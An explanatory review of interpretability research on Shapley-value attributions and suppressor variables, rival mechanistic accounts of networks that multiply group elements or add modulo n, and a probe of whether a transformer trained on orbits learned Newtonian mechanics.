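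Adding BMI to the list of features also made the other four look relatively less important. The same happens in the small example, where x1 would get an importance of 1 instead of 0.6 if x2 were not on the list. An analyst can therefore lower a feature's reported importance by listing more features that correlate with it, without changing the model.

Crediting an absent feature can still be useful. A bank might remove a sensitive attribute from its model but keep features that act as proxies for it. The attribute's interventional value would be zero, but its observational value could reveal the model's indirect dependence on it. Chen and colleagues add that other methods, such as correlation analysis, can also find these proxies.

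Their second experiment used records from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lending site, and a logistic regression that predicted whether a borrower would default. For each applicant, the researchers ranked the features by Shapley value and then set up to ten of them to their averages, one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking.

This result follows from the algebra. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum, so setting a feature to its average lowers them by β_i(x_i − μ_i), which is the feature's interventional value. No other ranking could do better on this test. The test still illustrates how interventional values can be used to predict the model's response to a change in its inputs. They don't predict whether the applicant would then be more likely to repay the loan.

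In the third experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how well Shapley values identify causes. They took real gene-expression measurements from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response by summing the expression of 40 genes chosen at random from 1,000 and adding noise. They trained a Lasso model, a linear regression that sets many weights to zero, and ranked the genes by the average size of their Shapley values, once using observational values and once using interventional ones. Both rankings beat a random one, and the observational ranking recovered more of the 40 causal genes than the interventional one at each position in the list.

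The advantage of observational values comes from how Lasso treats correlated genes. Lasso tends to keep a few genes from each correlated group and drop the rest, which may include a causal gene. A dropped gene has an interventional value of zero, but its observational value can be high because it correlates with a gene that the model kept. Observational values also credit genes that merely correlate with a causal gene, so a high value makes a gene worth testing but does not show that it is a cause.

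The researchers got similar results by replacing Lasso with an elastic net, a linear regression that spreads weight across correlated features, and using interventional values. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, whereas preparing the observational calculation took six hours on a laptop. When the aim is to learn about the genes, changing the model can therefore be an alternative to changing the explanation method.

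### Inputs that could not occur

Interventional values also have a weakness, because they rely on unrealistic inputs. In the two-feature example, the calculation may combine x1 = 1 with x2 = −2. Among real cases with x1 = 1, x2 averages 0.8 with a standard deviation of 0.6, so −2 is more than four standard deviations below the mean. This does no harm when f returns x1, but a neural network may behave erratically on inputs so unlike its training data.

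Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues showed in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) that this can make an explanation wrong. They generated 10,000 points with 20 features each. In 99% of the points, all the features were close to 0 or all were close to 1. The rest were outliers, in which the first five features were close to 0 and the other fifteen close to 1, or the reverse. A standard outlier detector found every outlier. A correct explanation of an outlier should give the first five features the five largest Shapley values. Interventional values were wrong by this test for about a quarter of the outliers when the data had very little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Observational values had a far lower error rate.

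The errors arose because mixing features from different points creates new outliers. The detector did produce the scores for those mixtures, but they don't reliably show why a particular point stands out from the real data.

Frye and colleagues also trained a network on census records to predict whether a person's income exceeds $50,000, then fine-tuned it with a penalty for depending on sex. The fine-tuned network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5% of the data. Its interventional value for sex dropped to zero, while the observational values were similar for both networks. They regard the zero as a failure, because the two networks treat real people almost identically. The zero would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether predictions still differ between men and women. However, the observational value hardly changes when the network stops responding to the sex field,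 so it would mislead an auditor who wants to know whether the network responds to that field.

If a model's predicted probabilities are exactly right, the observational v(S) equals p(y | x_S), the probability of the label given the known features. This formula doesn't contain f, so every such model would get the same explanation, and that explanation would be a claim about the data.

To check how close a real model comes to this, Frye and colleagues trained a random forest (a collection of decision trees) to predict whether someone had taken LSD from ten yes-or-no features, such as whether they had taken ecstasy. They then trained a separate forest on each of the 1,024 possible subsets of the features and calculated Shapley values from the forests' accuracies. These values agreed with the original forest's observational Shapley values, so someone could have obtained much the same explanation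 without looking at the original forest.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose ManifoldShap, a compromise that keeps the interventions but evaluates the model only on realistic inputs. They object that purely interventional values depend on model behaviour that may never matter in practice, and observational values depend too heavily on the data. But ManifoldShap assigns the same values to the earlier predictors A, which returns x1, and B, which returns x2, because they differ only on inputs that never occur in the data.

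Chen and colleagues answer both objections by saying that the choice depends on the question. An applicant who was refused a loan wants an explanation that is "true to the model", while a biologist wants one that is "true to the data". In a 2022 survey that shares three authors with the earlier paper, Chen, Covert and colleagues instead distinguish between a model's functional form and its informational dependencies. The newer wording is more accurate because an imperfect model's observational values depend on its outputs as well as on the data.

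Nobody has settled the matter since then, and some recent work treats it as a choice that researchers should disclose. In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) survey 105 works and conclude that every attribution method makes assumptions. They note that the two versions agree only when the features are independent, and they propose a ten-item checklist for reporting such choices. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) describes the interventional version as the most common.

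Asking users which version they prefer is unlikely to help, because their ratings measure how plausible an explanation seems rather than how faithfully it describes the model. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026), analysts gave the highest clarity rating to a variant that fills in each unknown feature independently of the others, which makes unrealistic inputs even more likely.

### A useful feature that is unrelated to the label

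The opposite case is a feature that the model needs even though it has no correlation with the label. Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, give an example with two channels of a brain recording. One channel records the signal of interest s plus a disturbance d, such as the heartbeat (x1 = s + d), and the other records only the disturbance (x2 = d). The best predictor of s is x1 − x2, which recovers it exactly. The two weights are equal in size, although x2 contains no information about s. A feature like x2, which the model uses to remove noise from another feature, is called a *suppressor variable*.

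A channel that looks useless on its own can get the larger weight. In a second example from the same paper, the two classes differ only in x1, but the noise in the two channels is correlated. The best linear classifier gives x2 twice the weight of x1. With both channels, the correlation between the classifier's output and the class is 0.92, compared with 0.83 for x1 alone and 0.04 for x2 alone.

Observational Shapley values do not solve this problem. Suppose s and d are independent standard normal variables, and in one recording s = 1 and d = −1. Then x1 = 0, x2 = −1, and the model returns 1. The interventional values are 0 for x1 and 1 for x2, so they attribute the whole output to the suppressor, x2. The observational values are 0.5 each, because x2 alone does not help predict s but helps a great deal once x1 is known. The 0.5 for x2 is therefore a reasonable measure of what x2 adds to x1,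 but it would be wrong to take it as a sign that x2 itself is related to the label.

In *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*, Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) derived formulas for a two-feature problem of this kind. They found that both versions of SHAP give the suppressor a non-zero value whenever the noise is correlated, as do several other popular methods, including LIME. Researchers often check whether an attribution is faithful by removing a feature and measuring the loss of accuracy, but these tests also count the suppressor as important.

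For linear models, Haufe and colleagues propose replacing each feature's weight with the covariance between the feature and the model's output. They call the result an *activation pattern*. In the first example, the covariance of x1 = s + d with the output s is the variance of s, while the covariance of x2 = d with s is zero. The pattern is therefore nonzero only for x1.

Whether someone needs the pattern or the weights depends on their purpose. A surgeon who wants to know which brain areas carry a function should look at the pattern, since an area that doesn't carry the function could still have a large weight. An engineer who wants to know what happens if the second sensor fails needs the weights, which show that if x2 goes to zero, the output becomes s + d and contains the heartbeat again.

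Patterns also miss features that matter only in combination. If two independent features are each equally likely to be −1 or 1 and the label is their product, neither feature has any covariance with the label, although together they determine it. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) addresses suppressors in more complex models, where the weights and covariances of a single linear model are not enough.

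### What it means to use a feature

Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024, revised April 2026) argue in *Explainable AI needs formalization* that suppressors cast doubt on the idea of a model "using" a feature. In the heartbeat example, a stronger heartbeat raises x1 and x2 by the same amount, so the output stays the same. In that sense the model has become insensitive to the heartbeat. But if someone edits only x2, the output changes. Both statements are correct because the first is about an intervention on the heart and the second is about an intervention on the model's input.

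Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, and normal blood pressure rises with age. A good model will use age to correct the blood-pressure reading. A doctor who sees a high importance for age may wrongly conclude that older patients are at greater risk or that the model is faulty.

The same ambiguity arises in hiring. If a test underrates women by a fixed amount, an accurate model will add that amount back, so it must use the applicant's sex. Another model might use sex to mark women down. Sex would have non-zero importance in both models. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues conclude that judging how a model uses a protected attribute requires information about the data as well as an attribution. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) argue similarly in *Feature salience* that attribution alone cannot show whether a model uses an image's watermark as a shortcut to the label or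 filters it out as a nuisance.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, argue that data without causal knowledge is not enough either. In their simulated example, a patient eats breakfast before a diabetes test. Both diabetes and carbohydrates raise blood glucose, but breakfast size is unrelated to whether the patient has diabetes. Observational Shapley values still make a large breakfast look like evidence against diabetes, because once the glucose reading is known, a large breakfast explains some of it and so makes diabetes less likely. In another simulation, with two measures of blood sugar among the features, a high BMI appeared to protect against diabetes although it was a cause of the disease.

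Their modified Shapley values treat the other features as if someone had set them by intervention rather than just observed them. Breakfast then gets a value of zero, and BMI recovers its expected sign. The method requires knowing, or being able to infer, which variables cause which, and most datasets lack a reliable causal diagram. The formula also uses the label in place of the model's output, so even with a correct diagram, the values describe diabetes rather than how any particular model predicts it.

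## Rival accounts of how small networks multiply group elements

Three research teams have given different accounts of how the same kind of small network multiplies group elements. Mathematicians know the rule for group multiplication completely, every possible input fits in a table, and the networks learn to answer nearly all of them correctly. This avoids a problem with diabetes models. Nobody knows the full rule that links blood glucose or body mass index to diabetes, so disagreements about a model are easily confused with disagreements about the disease.

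### The task and the network

A permutation rearranges a fixed number of objects. With three objects, [2 3 1] moves the object in position 1 to position 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. The product xy means "do y, then x". Suppose y swaps positions 2 and 3, and x swaps positions 1 and 2. The first object stays in position 1 and then moves to 2. The second moves to 3 and stays there, and the third moves to 2 and then to 1, so xy = [2 3 1]. In the opposite order, yx = [3 1 2].

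A *group* is a set in which any two elements have a product, the product is associative, one element changes nothing, and every element has an inverse that undoes it. One example is S3, the six permutations of three objects. Most of the experiments use S5, the 120 permutations of five objects, which gives 14,400 pairs of inputs.

The network has one hidden layer. Each hidden unit, or neuron, looks up one number for x and another for y, adds them, and replaces a negative sum with zero, an operation called ReLU. Every candidate answer z then gets a score, its *logit*:

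logit(z) = Σ u_i(z) · ReLU[l_i(x) + r_i(y)]

The sum runs over the neurons i, and some versions add a constant for each z. The answer is the z with the highest logit. Anyone can print out all the numbers l, r and u, so the dispute is about what they do together.

### Multiplying matrices

*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) proposes that the network multiplies group elements by multiplying matrices. A *representation* of a group assigns a matrix to each element so that the matrix of xy is the matrix of x times the matrix of y. In this account, the network looks up the matrices for x and y and uses its ReLU neurons to multiply them. For each candidate answer z, it then multiplies the result by the matrix of z's inverse and takes the trace, the sum of the diagonal entries. The trace is largest when z = xy.

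We can represent each permutation in S3 by a 3×3 matrix with a 1 in column i and row j when the permutation moves position i to position j. The rows of x's matrix are 010, 100 and 001, and those of y's are 100, 001 and 010. Their product has rows 001, 100 and 010, the matrix of [2 3 1]. The trace in the last step counts the objects that xy and z send to the same position, so it is 3 when z is the right answer and 1 or 0 otherwise.

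These matrices split into a part that is the same for every permutation and a two-dimensional part called the *standard representation*, whose trace is 1 less than that of the full matrix. The standard representation is *irreducible*, meaning it cannot be split further. Another irreducible representation, the *sign*, is 1 for permutations made of an even number of swaps and −1 for the rest.

In the main S5 network, the logits had a correlation of 0.767 with the traces of the standard representation, 0.509 with the traces of the sign representation, and zero with those of the other four non-trivial irreducible representations. The standard and sign representations together explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits. Keeping only that part of the logits reduced the loss (the average negative log-probability of the right answer) by 70%.

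Any network that answers correctly will show some correlation. A plain look-up table, with a logit of 1 for the right answer and 0 for everything else, would have a correlation of 0.37 with the standard traces and 0.09 with the sign. It would also have correlations of 0.37 to 0.55 with the other four, so this network's zero correlations with those four rule out a plain look-up table.

The weights show the same two representations. The matrix of input weights had rank 17 out of a possible 120, with 16 dimensions for the entries of the 4×4 standard matrices and 1 for the sign. Of the 128 neurons, 119 used only the standard representation, 7 used only the sign, and 2 were always off.

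Chughtai and colleagues also looked for the product xy in the standard neurons' outputs. Entries of the standard matrix of xy accounted for 11.3% of the variance in those outputs, and entries of the separate matrices for x and y accounted for 76.7%. Deleting the part that depended on xy raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55, above the 4.79 from guessing evenly among 120 answers. Deleting the parts that depended on x or y separately made no difference. They found similar patterns in networks trained on seven groups, although networks with different random starting weights often used different representations.

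### Comparing cosets

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, used the same set-up for S5 and S6 and found no matrix multiplication except for the sign, whose matrices are single numbers. They explain the networks using subgroups and cosets. A *subgroup* is a smaller group inside the group, such as the two permutations in S3 that leave position 1 alone. Multiplying every member of a subgroup by one fixed element gives a *coset*. One coset of this subgroup contains all the permutations that move position 1 to position 3.

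Suppose a neuron has to test whether xy moves position 1 to position 3. Permutation y takes the object in position 1 to some middle position, and x fills position 3 from some middle position. The product xy moves position 1 to position 3 exactly when these middle positions are the same. So the neuron can give middle positions 1, 2 and 3 the values −1, 0 and 1, and subtract y's value from x's. With x and y as before, y leaves the object in position 1 where it is (value −1), and x leaves the object in position 3 where it is (value 1). The difference is 2, not 0, so xy does not move position 1 to position 3.

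A difference of zero means that the product moves position 1 to position 3. A positive difference makes the neuron fire, which raises the logits of all the candidates that do not move position 1 to position 3. ReLU sets negative differences to zero, so other neurons, such as ones with the signs reversed, have to cover those cases. S5 has 25 such tests, and their results together identify the product.

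Stander and colleagues trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6. For each neuron, they searched all the subgroups for the one whose cosets best matched the neuron's values, and divided the sum of the variances within its cosets by the total variance. The ratio was below 1 for over 99.2% of neurons, and below a millionth for most of those. When they removed the neurons with a ratio of 1 or more, 126 of the 128 S5 networks kept the same accuracy, and the other two fell to 98% and 99%.

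### What the tests can distinguish

The correlations with traces are consistent with both accounts. In S3, the number of objects that xy and z send to the same position equals the number of these cosets that contain both xy and z. Stander and colleagues prove a more general version of this link, so a network that counts shared cosets will have logits that correlate with traces.

Finding the matrix of xy in the neurons doesn't show which account is right either. The output of the neuron above, averaged over all pairs with the same product, is 0 when the product moves position 1 to position 3 and 2/3 when it doesn't, so the average gives one entry of the product's matrix. Nine such neurons, none of which multiplies matrices, give the whole matrix.

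The damage from deleting the product's matrix is also less informative than it looks. The output layer only adds up weighted neuron outputs, so if we delete everything in those outputs that depends on the product, a candidate's average logit will be the same for every product. The network then cannot always be right, whatever method it used. The informative result is that nearly all the damage came from one representation.

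The coset pattern is better evidence against the original matrix account, which does not explain it. A neuron could mix the entries of a matrix in many ways, and most mixtures would not be constant on cosets. But Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* that a function that is constant on cosets usually mixes several irreducible representations, while each trained neuron uses only one. The coset account does not explain this restriction.

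Stander and colleagues also changed the networks and checked whether performance changed as they expected. Wu and colleagues repeated these interventions on networks trained to add modulo 53, where numbers wrap around to 0 after 52. Because 53 is prime, this group's only subgroups are itself and the one containing only 0, so the coset account cannot apply.

| Change to the network | S5 accuracy | S5 loss | Modulo 53 accuracy | Modulo 53 loss |
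| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 99.99% | 0.000002 | 99.55% | 0.071 |
| Exchange the weights for x and y | 1% | 4.76 | 3.85% | 4.15 |
| Reverse the sign of x's numbers only | 0% | 22.39 | 0% | 17.2 |
| Reverse both signs | 100% | 0.000002 | 99.69% | 0.066 |
| Replace ReLU with the absolute value | 100% | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 99.88% | 0.0045 |
| Add noise with mean 1 | 88% | 0.029 | 49.80% | 1.79 |
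| Add noise with mean −1 | 98% | 0.0021 | 83.17% | 0.78 |

The changes had effects in the same direction in both groups, so they are weak evidence for cosets. For example, replacing ReLU with the absolute value lowered the loss, which Stander and colleagues had considered strange and specific to their account. ReLU(s) equals s/2 + |s|/2, and in these networks the s/2 terms nearly cancel in the sum over neurons. The replacement therefore roughly doubles the logits, which lowers the loss of any network that already gets nearly every answer right.

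### A set of points and a shared direction

Wu and colleagues' own account combines the two observations. A *ρ-set* is a finite set of points that the matrices of a representation ρ permute. The three corners of an equilateral triangle form a ρ-set for the standard representation of S3, and five equidistant points in four dimensions form one for that of S5. The network has at least one neuron for each ordered pair of points, and the numbers in all these neurons come from measuring the points along the same direction.

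In S3, projecting the triangle's corners onto a direction parallel to one side gives the values −1, 0 and 1, up to scale. There are nine neurons, one for each possible move from a position i to a position j, and each works like the coset neuron above. Every candidate z consists of three of these moves. Its score is minus the sum of the outputs of the three matching neurons, plus a constant that is the same for all candidates.

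For our x and y, the neuron for 1→1 outputs 1, the one for 1→3 outputs 2, the one for 3→3 outputs 1, and the other six output 0. The candidate [1 2 3] makes the moves 1→1, 2→2 and 3→3, so its score is −(1 + 0 + 1) = −2.

| Candidate z | Objects sent to the same position as by xy | Trace, standard representation | Score from the nine neurons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| [2 3 1], correct | 3 | 2 | 0 |
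| [2 1 3] | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| [1 3 2] | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| [3 2 1] | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| [1 2 3] | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| [3 1 2] | 0 | −1 | −2 |

The last two columns have a correlation of 0.89, although the nine neurons only subtract, clip and add. The columns differ on the three swaps, which have equal traces but unequal scores. Both columns are weighted sums of the entries of the same matrix, x⁻¹zy⁻¹. The trace gives the diagonal entries a weight of 1 and the others 0, while the neurons' weights depend on the chosen direction. Chughtai and colleagues therefore had nearly the right form for the output but had not worked out how the ReLU neurons produce it.

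The coset account leaves out the shared direction, so each neuron could use different numbers as long as they cancel when the middle positions match. With a shared direction and a complete set of pairs, the score depends only on x⁻¹zy⁻¹, so all 36 input pairs in S3 give the same six scores in some order.

Wu and colleagues' account also resolves a puzzle in *A Toy Model of Universality*. S5 has two four-dimensional irreducible representations, and networks learn the standard one much more often than the other. The smallest ρ-set has 5 points for the standard representation and 10 for the other, so a complete circuit needs at least 25 neurons for the standard representation and 100 for the other. Ranking representations by the size of their smallest ρ-set, rather than by dimension, gives the right order for how often networks learn them.

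### Turning an explanation into a proof

To test their account, Wu and colleagues used a method from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024). A program called a *verifier* receives the network's weights and an explanation, and returns an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong. Running the network on every input would give its exact accuracy without any explanation, so a useful explanation has to let the verifier give a good guarantee in less time.

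The verifier works in four steps.

1. Build an idealised network that follows the explanation exactly.
2. Find the margin by which its right answer beats the best wrong one.
3. Use the differences between the idealised and real weights to calculate how far the real logits could reduce that margin.
4. Count the inputs for which the margin is larger than the possible reduction.

The idealised nine-neuron network for S3 has a margin of 1 on every input, because the scores are always the same six numbers. If every logit in the real network is within 0.4 of its idealised value, the gap between the right answer and any wrong one can shrink by at most 0.8, so the real network is right on all 36 pairs.

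On 100 networks trained on S5, running every input took 2.20 seconds on average and confirmed 100% accuracy. The ρ-set verifier took 0.75 seconds and guaranteed accuracy of at least 50.4% on average, though most of its individual guarantees were close to either 100% or 0%. A verifier based on cosets could not guarantee accuracy above 0% for any network.

Wu and colleagues found that many of the networks with poor guarantees did not fit their account. In some, the direction varied between neurons, and others lacked some of the pairs of points. The 55 networks with neither problem had an average guarantee of 91.7%. Yet all 100 networks had neurons that used only one representation and were nearly constant on cosets, so the two earlier observations do not determine how the neurons work together.

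A high guarantee is strong evidence for the ρ-set account, because the verifier compares the actual weights with those the account requires. A guarantee of 0% is much weaker evidence against the coset account. Wu and colleagues had to decide how to turn an informal description into a program, and they acknowledge that some of their worst-case assumptions may have been too harsh. The coset account also leaves some details unspecified, and the guarantee is lower because the verifier has to assume the worst about them.

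The time saved doesn't account for the time spent finding the explanation. Wu and colleagues ran the step that identifies the ρ-sets several times for each network and kept the explanation with the highest guarantee. Choosing the best run can't produce a false guarantee, but it makes the method look more reliable than a single run would. They also could not get meaningful limits on the loss. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, which tested the method on networks that find the largest of several numbers, identifies the build-up of small, patternless errors as a key obstacle.

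They also have evidence that doesn't depend on a worst-case calculation. In the networks that fit the account, replacing all the trained weights with the idealised ones always lowered the loss, so the parts of the weights that the account leaves out were not helping these networks.

### Addition on a circle

There has been a similar dispute about addition modulo n. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) describes two methods that both place the numbers around a circle. To add 3 and 5 on a 12-hour clock face, the "clock" method adds the two angles and gets 8. The "pizza" method averages the two points, which gives a point in the direction of 4, and then doubles that angle to get 8. The pizza method fails when the numbers are opposite each other, such as 2 and 8, because their average is the centre of the circle, which has no direction. A network can compensate by using several circles that arrange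 the numbers differently.

The pizza account originally relied on trying every input to show that the ReLU layer doubles the angle. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues explained how the layer does this in *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024). Each neuron responds most strongly to one angle and writes its output at almost exactly twice that angle. Adding up the neurons' outputs approximates an integral, just as narrow rectangles approximate the area under a curve, and the integral's exact value contains the doubled angle. They used this to bound the layer's error without running every pair of inputs.

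Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, questioned whether the "clock" and "pizza" methods occur separately. They downloaded one network of each type from the original project and examined the first layer after the two inputs combine. In both networks, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variation and formed the filled disc expected from adding two points on a circle. The clock method would have produced only the rim of the disc. They concluded that the clock method is possible in theory but does not arise naturally.

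In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) extend the coset idea to cases like addition modulo 53. They define an *approximate coset* as a run of neighbouring numbers on one of the circles, and prove that a first-layer neuron with a wave-shaped response fires only on such a run. This covers both the clock and the pizza, so someone who knows only that a network uses approximate cosets can't tell which calculation it performs. They conjecture that the account extends to all groups.

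### Where the dispute stands

Recent theoretical work supports describing single neurons in terms of representations. In *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a similar network that squares each sum instead of applying ReLU and is trained on every pair of inputs. They prove that, with probability one over the random starting weights, training drives each neuron to a single irreducible representation (together with its complex conjugate). Three rank-one matrices then describe the neuron's weights for x, y and z, and each matrix is proportional to a product of the other two. Wu and colleagues had observed nearly the same relation in ReLU networks.

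There is also new support for matrix multiplication. In *Learning words in groups*, Shutman, Louidor and Tessler (2025) found that a network can effectively carry out an efficient form of it, like Volker Strassen's method for multiplying 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight. Their clearest results come from a substitute network that multiplies pairs of numbers directly, but they report qualitatively similar behaviour in the ordinary kind. This is a reason not to generalise from the failure to find matrix multiplication in the S5 networks.

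How the neurons combine is less certain. He and colleagues give a complete account only for groups in which order doesn't matter, such as addition modulo n, which excludes S5. The ρ-set account applies to S5, but it failed to fit 45 of the 100 networks trained on S5, 48% of those trained on S4, and 78% of those trained on the even permutations of five objects. Wu and colleagues do not have a full explanation of how those networks reach their answers.

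## A model that predicts orbits without using Newton's law

The networks that multiply group elements are small enough to print out every weight. Planetary motion also follows a short, fully known rule, but the best-known study of a network trained on it used one with 109 million parameters, too many for anyone to read one by one. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained this network, a transformer like those behind large language models, to predict the positions of planets. They then looked at how it learned new tasks.

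Newton's law of gravitation, F = G·m₁·m₂/r², gives the force F between a planet and its star in terms of their masses m₁ and m₂, the distance r between them, and a constant G. Every orbit in the training data obeys this law. That is a claim about the data, and it would be true whatever the network had learned.

### Two ways to predict an orbit

Newton's method needs a planet's last two positions and the pull of the star. If **r** is the planet's position relative to a star of mass M, and Δt is a short time step, then:

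**r**(next) ≈ 2**r**(now) − **r**(previous) − GM·Δt²·**r**(now)/r³

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends it towards the star.

Johannes Kepler, who worked decades before Newton, used geometry instead of forces. With the star at the origin, every point (x, y) on an elliptical orbit satisfies r = p − ax − by, where r is the distance from the star and p, a and b are constants. Three known positions give three equations, which are enough to find the constants and therefore the ellipse. The line from the star to the planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times, which determines where on the ellipse the planet will be at any later moment.

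A network could predict a planet's orbit around one star by calculating the force at each step or by following an ellipse, so accurate predictions cannot show which method it uses. The two methods would give different predictions if a second star passed by, because Newton's method could add a second force, while the ellipse method would fail because the path would no longer be an ellipse. The training data contains no such cases. Vafa and colleagues left out even the weak pull between planets and generated the paths by solving Kepler's equation, which gives a planet's place on its ellipse at a given time. Their simulator therefore did not need to calculate a force at each step.

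### Training and accuracy

Each simulated solar system had a star of 0.5 to 5 solar masses and one to ten planets. Vafa and colleagues recorded positions every week in half of the systems and every six months in the rest. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins between −50 and 50 astronomical units (AU, the distance from the Earth to the Sun), so the network predicted a bin rather than an exact coordinate. The training set contained 10 million systems and 20 billion tokens, and the network went through it 25 times.

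On new systems, the network's predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variance in the positions. For predictions one step ahead, its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a baseline that assumes the planet doesn't move. After 100 steps, when the network worked from its own earlier predictions, its error was still about 1,000 times smaller than the baseline's.

### The inductive bias probe

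A learner's *inductive bias* is its tendency to learn some functions rather than others when several fit the data. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network that has learned Newtonian mechanics should tend to learn functions of the quantities in Newton's theory, even on a new task. Their *inductive bias probe* tests for this tendency.

1. Choose a supposed *state*, meaning the facts about each input that should matter.
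2. Make many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state.
3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the network on each dataset.
4. Give all the copies the same new inputs and record their predictions.
5. Check whether inputs with the same state get the same predictions, and inputs with different states get different ones.

In the paper's simplest test, an agent moves along a row of five positions, starting at position 1. The sequences "right, right, left" and "right, stay, stay" both end at position 2, while "right, right, stay" ends at position 3. Each small dataset assigns a random label, 0 or 1, to every position. A network that extrapolates from the agent's position gives the first two sequences the same label in every dataset, and often gives the third a different one. A network that extrapolates from the last move would instead give the second and third sequences the same label.

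The probe doesn't score accuracy, because a small dataset may leave several correct ways to extrapolate. It compares predictions with each other. For orbits, the similarity of two inputs x and x′ is

I(x, x′) = −average over datasets D of [m_D(x) − m_D(x′)]²

where m_D is the copy fine-tuned on dataset D. Vafa and colleagues compared these similarities with those of an "oracle", a simple model that receives the true state directly.

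The researchers described the state of an orbit with six numbers giving the two masses, the relative position and the relative velocity. They made 100 datasets of 100 examples. Each dataset used a different weighted sum of the six numbers as the output. Copies of the model fine-tuned on these datasets often gave similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

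Part of this test was unfair to the network. A planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same path whatever its mass, so very little about that mass can be inferred from the positions. An orbit predictor based entirely on Newton's law would have the same difficulty. Vafa and colleagues also ran a version that largely avoids this problem. They trained a network on pairs of bodies with more similar masses, which can be inferred from the bodies' motion around their common centre. They also gave the fine-tuned copies two labelled points from every orbit, but the result was still poor.

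### Looking for a force law in the outputs

In a more direct test, the researchers fine-tuned the original network to predict the force on each planet in our solar system, using the true forces at 1% of the positions. They rescaled the forces so that the largest on each orbit was 1, which removes the masses from the problem. The correct force points towards the Sun and has size (r_min/r)², where r_min is the planet's closest distance to the Sun. At twice that distance, it is 0.25. Even a network that predicts orbits by Kepler's method has the positions needed to work this out. The predicted forces were still visibly wrong in both size and direction.

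Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network to predict the size of the force, without rescaling. They trained it on 9,000 two-body systems plus two points from each of 1,000 test systems. To find out what law its predictions followed, they used *symbolic regression*, a computer search for a short formula that fits the data. The search could combine the masses and the distance using addition, multiplication, inverses, sines, cosines and exponentials. They ran it on five samples of predictions, which they call "galaxies".

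| Sample | Formula for the size of the force, up to a constant factor |
| --- | --- |
| Newton's law | m₁m₂/r² |
| Galaxy 1 | [sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45] / (1/r + m₂) |
| Galaxy 2 | cos(cos(2.19·m₁)) |
| Galaxy 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| Galaxy 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| Galaxy 5 | cos(cos(e^m₂)) |

When the researchers ran the same search on the oracle's predictions, it returned Newton's law for all five samples. The search can therefore find the law when predictions follow it closely, so its failure on the fine-tuned network's predictions is good evidence that they do not.

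Symbolic regression provides much weaker evidence for the formulas it did return, because it returns the best formula it finds even when every candidate fits badly. Three of the formulas do not contain the distance, and their values range only from about 0.54 to 1. Newton's force changes by a factor of 19,600 between 0.3 and 42 AU, the range of orbit sizes in the training data.

Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer extrapolates as if it had a different law for each galaxy. But the five galaxies are random samples of 1,000 points from the same test set, and the predictions all come from one fine-tuned network, which computes one function. The formulas more likely differ because no short formula fitted, which made the search unstable.

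The oracle also has an easier task than the transformer, because it receives the masses, positions and velocities that the transformer has to infer. Its results show that the labels are sufficient for a learner that already has the state. They don't show that another learner could have inferred the state from the positions.

The paper includes a smaller test of o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three leading language models from 2025. Each model received 450 positions from each of five solar systems, with the size of the force given at ten of them, and had to predict it at the rest. The prompt did not identify the numbers as forces. Most of the predictions were poor, but the models' training text contains plenty of physics, so failing to apply a law to unlabelled numbers doesn't show that a model hasn't learned it.

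### Grouping states by the next legal move

Vafa and colleagues also applied the probe to the row of positions and to the board game Othello, using five types of network. After training, the networks almost always predicted legal moves. Their probe scores, which run from 0 for an uninformative model to 1 for a perfect one, were much lower. With five positions in the row, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating the same state alike and 0.68 for telling different states apart. The LSTM, an older type of network, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

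The researchers suggest that the networks group states by which moves are legal next. In the row of five, the agent can't move left from position 1 or right from position 5, but it can make any move from positions 2, 3 and 4. A network could therefore predict the legal moves while treating the middle three positions as one. All five types of network were worse at telling two different states apart when the states had the same legal moves. The transformer scored 0.63 on those pairs and 0.71 on the others. In Othello, its scores were 0.46 and 0.63.

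These gaps are evidence that the networks tend to group states, but the networks still distinguish many states within a group. Positions 2 and 4 allow the same next move, but a step left takes the agent from 2 to 1 and from 4 to 3. A network that always predicts legal moves must track that difference, even if its fine-tuned copies make little use of it.

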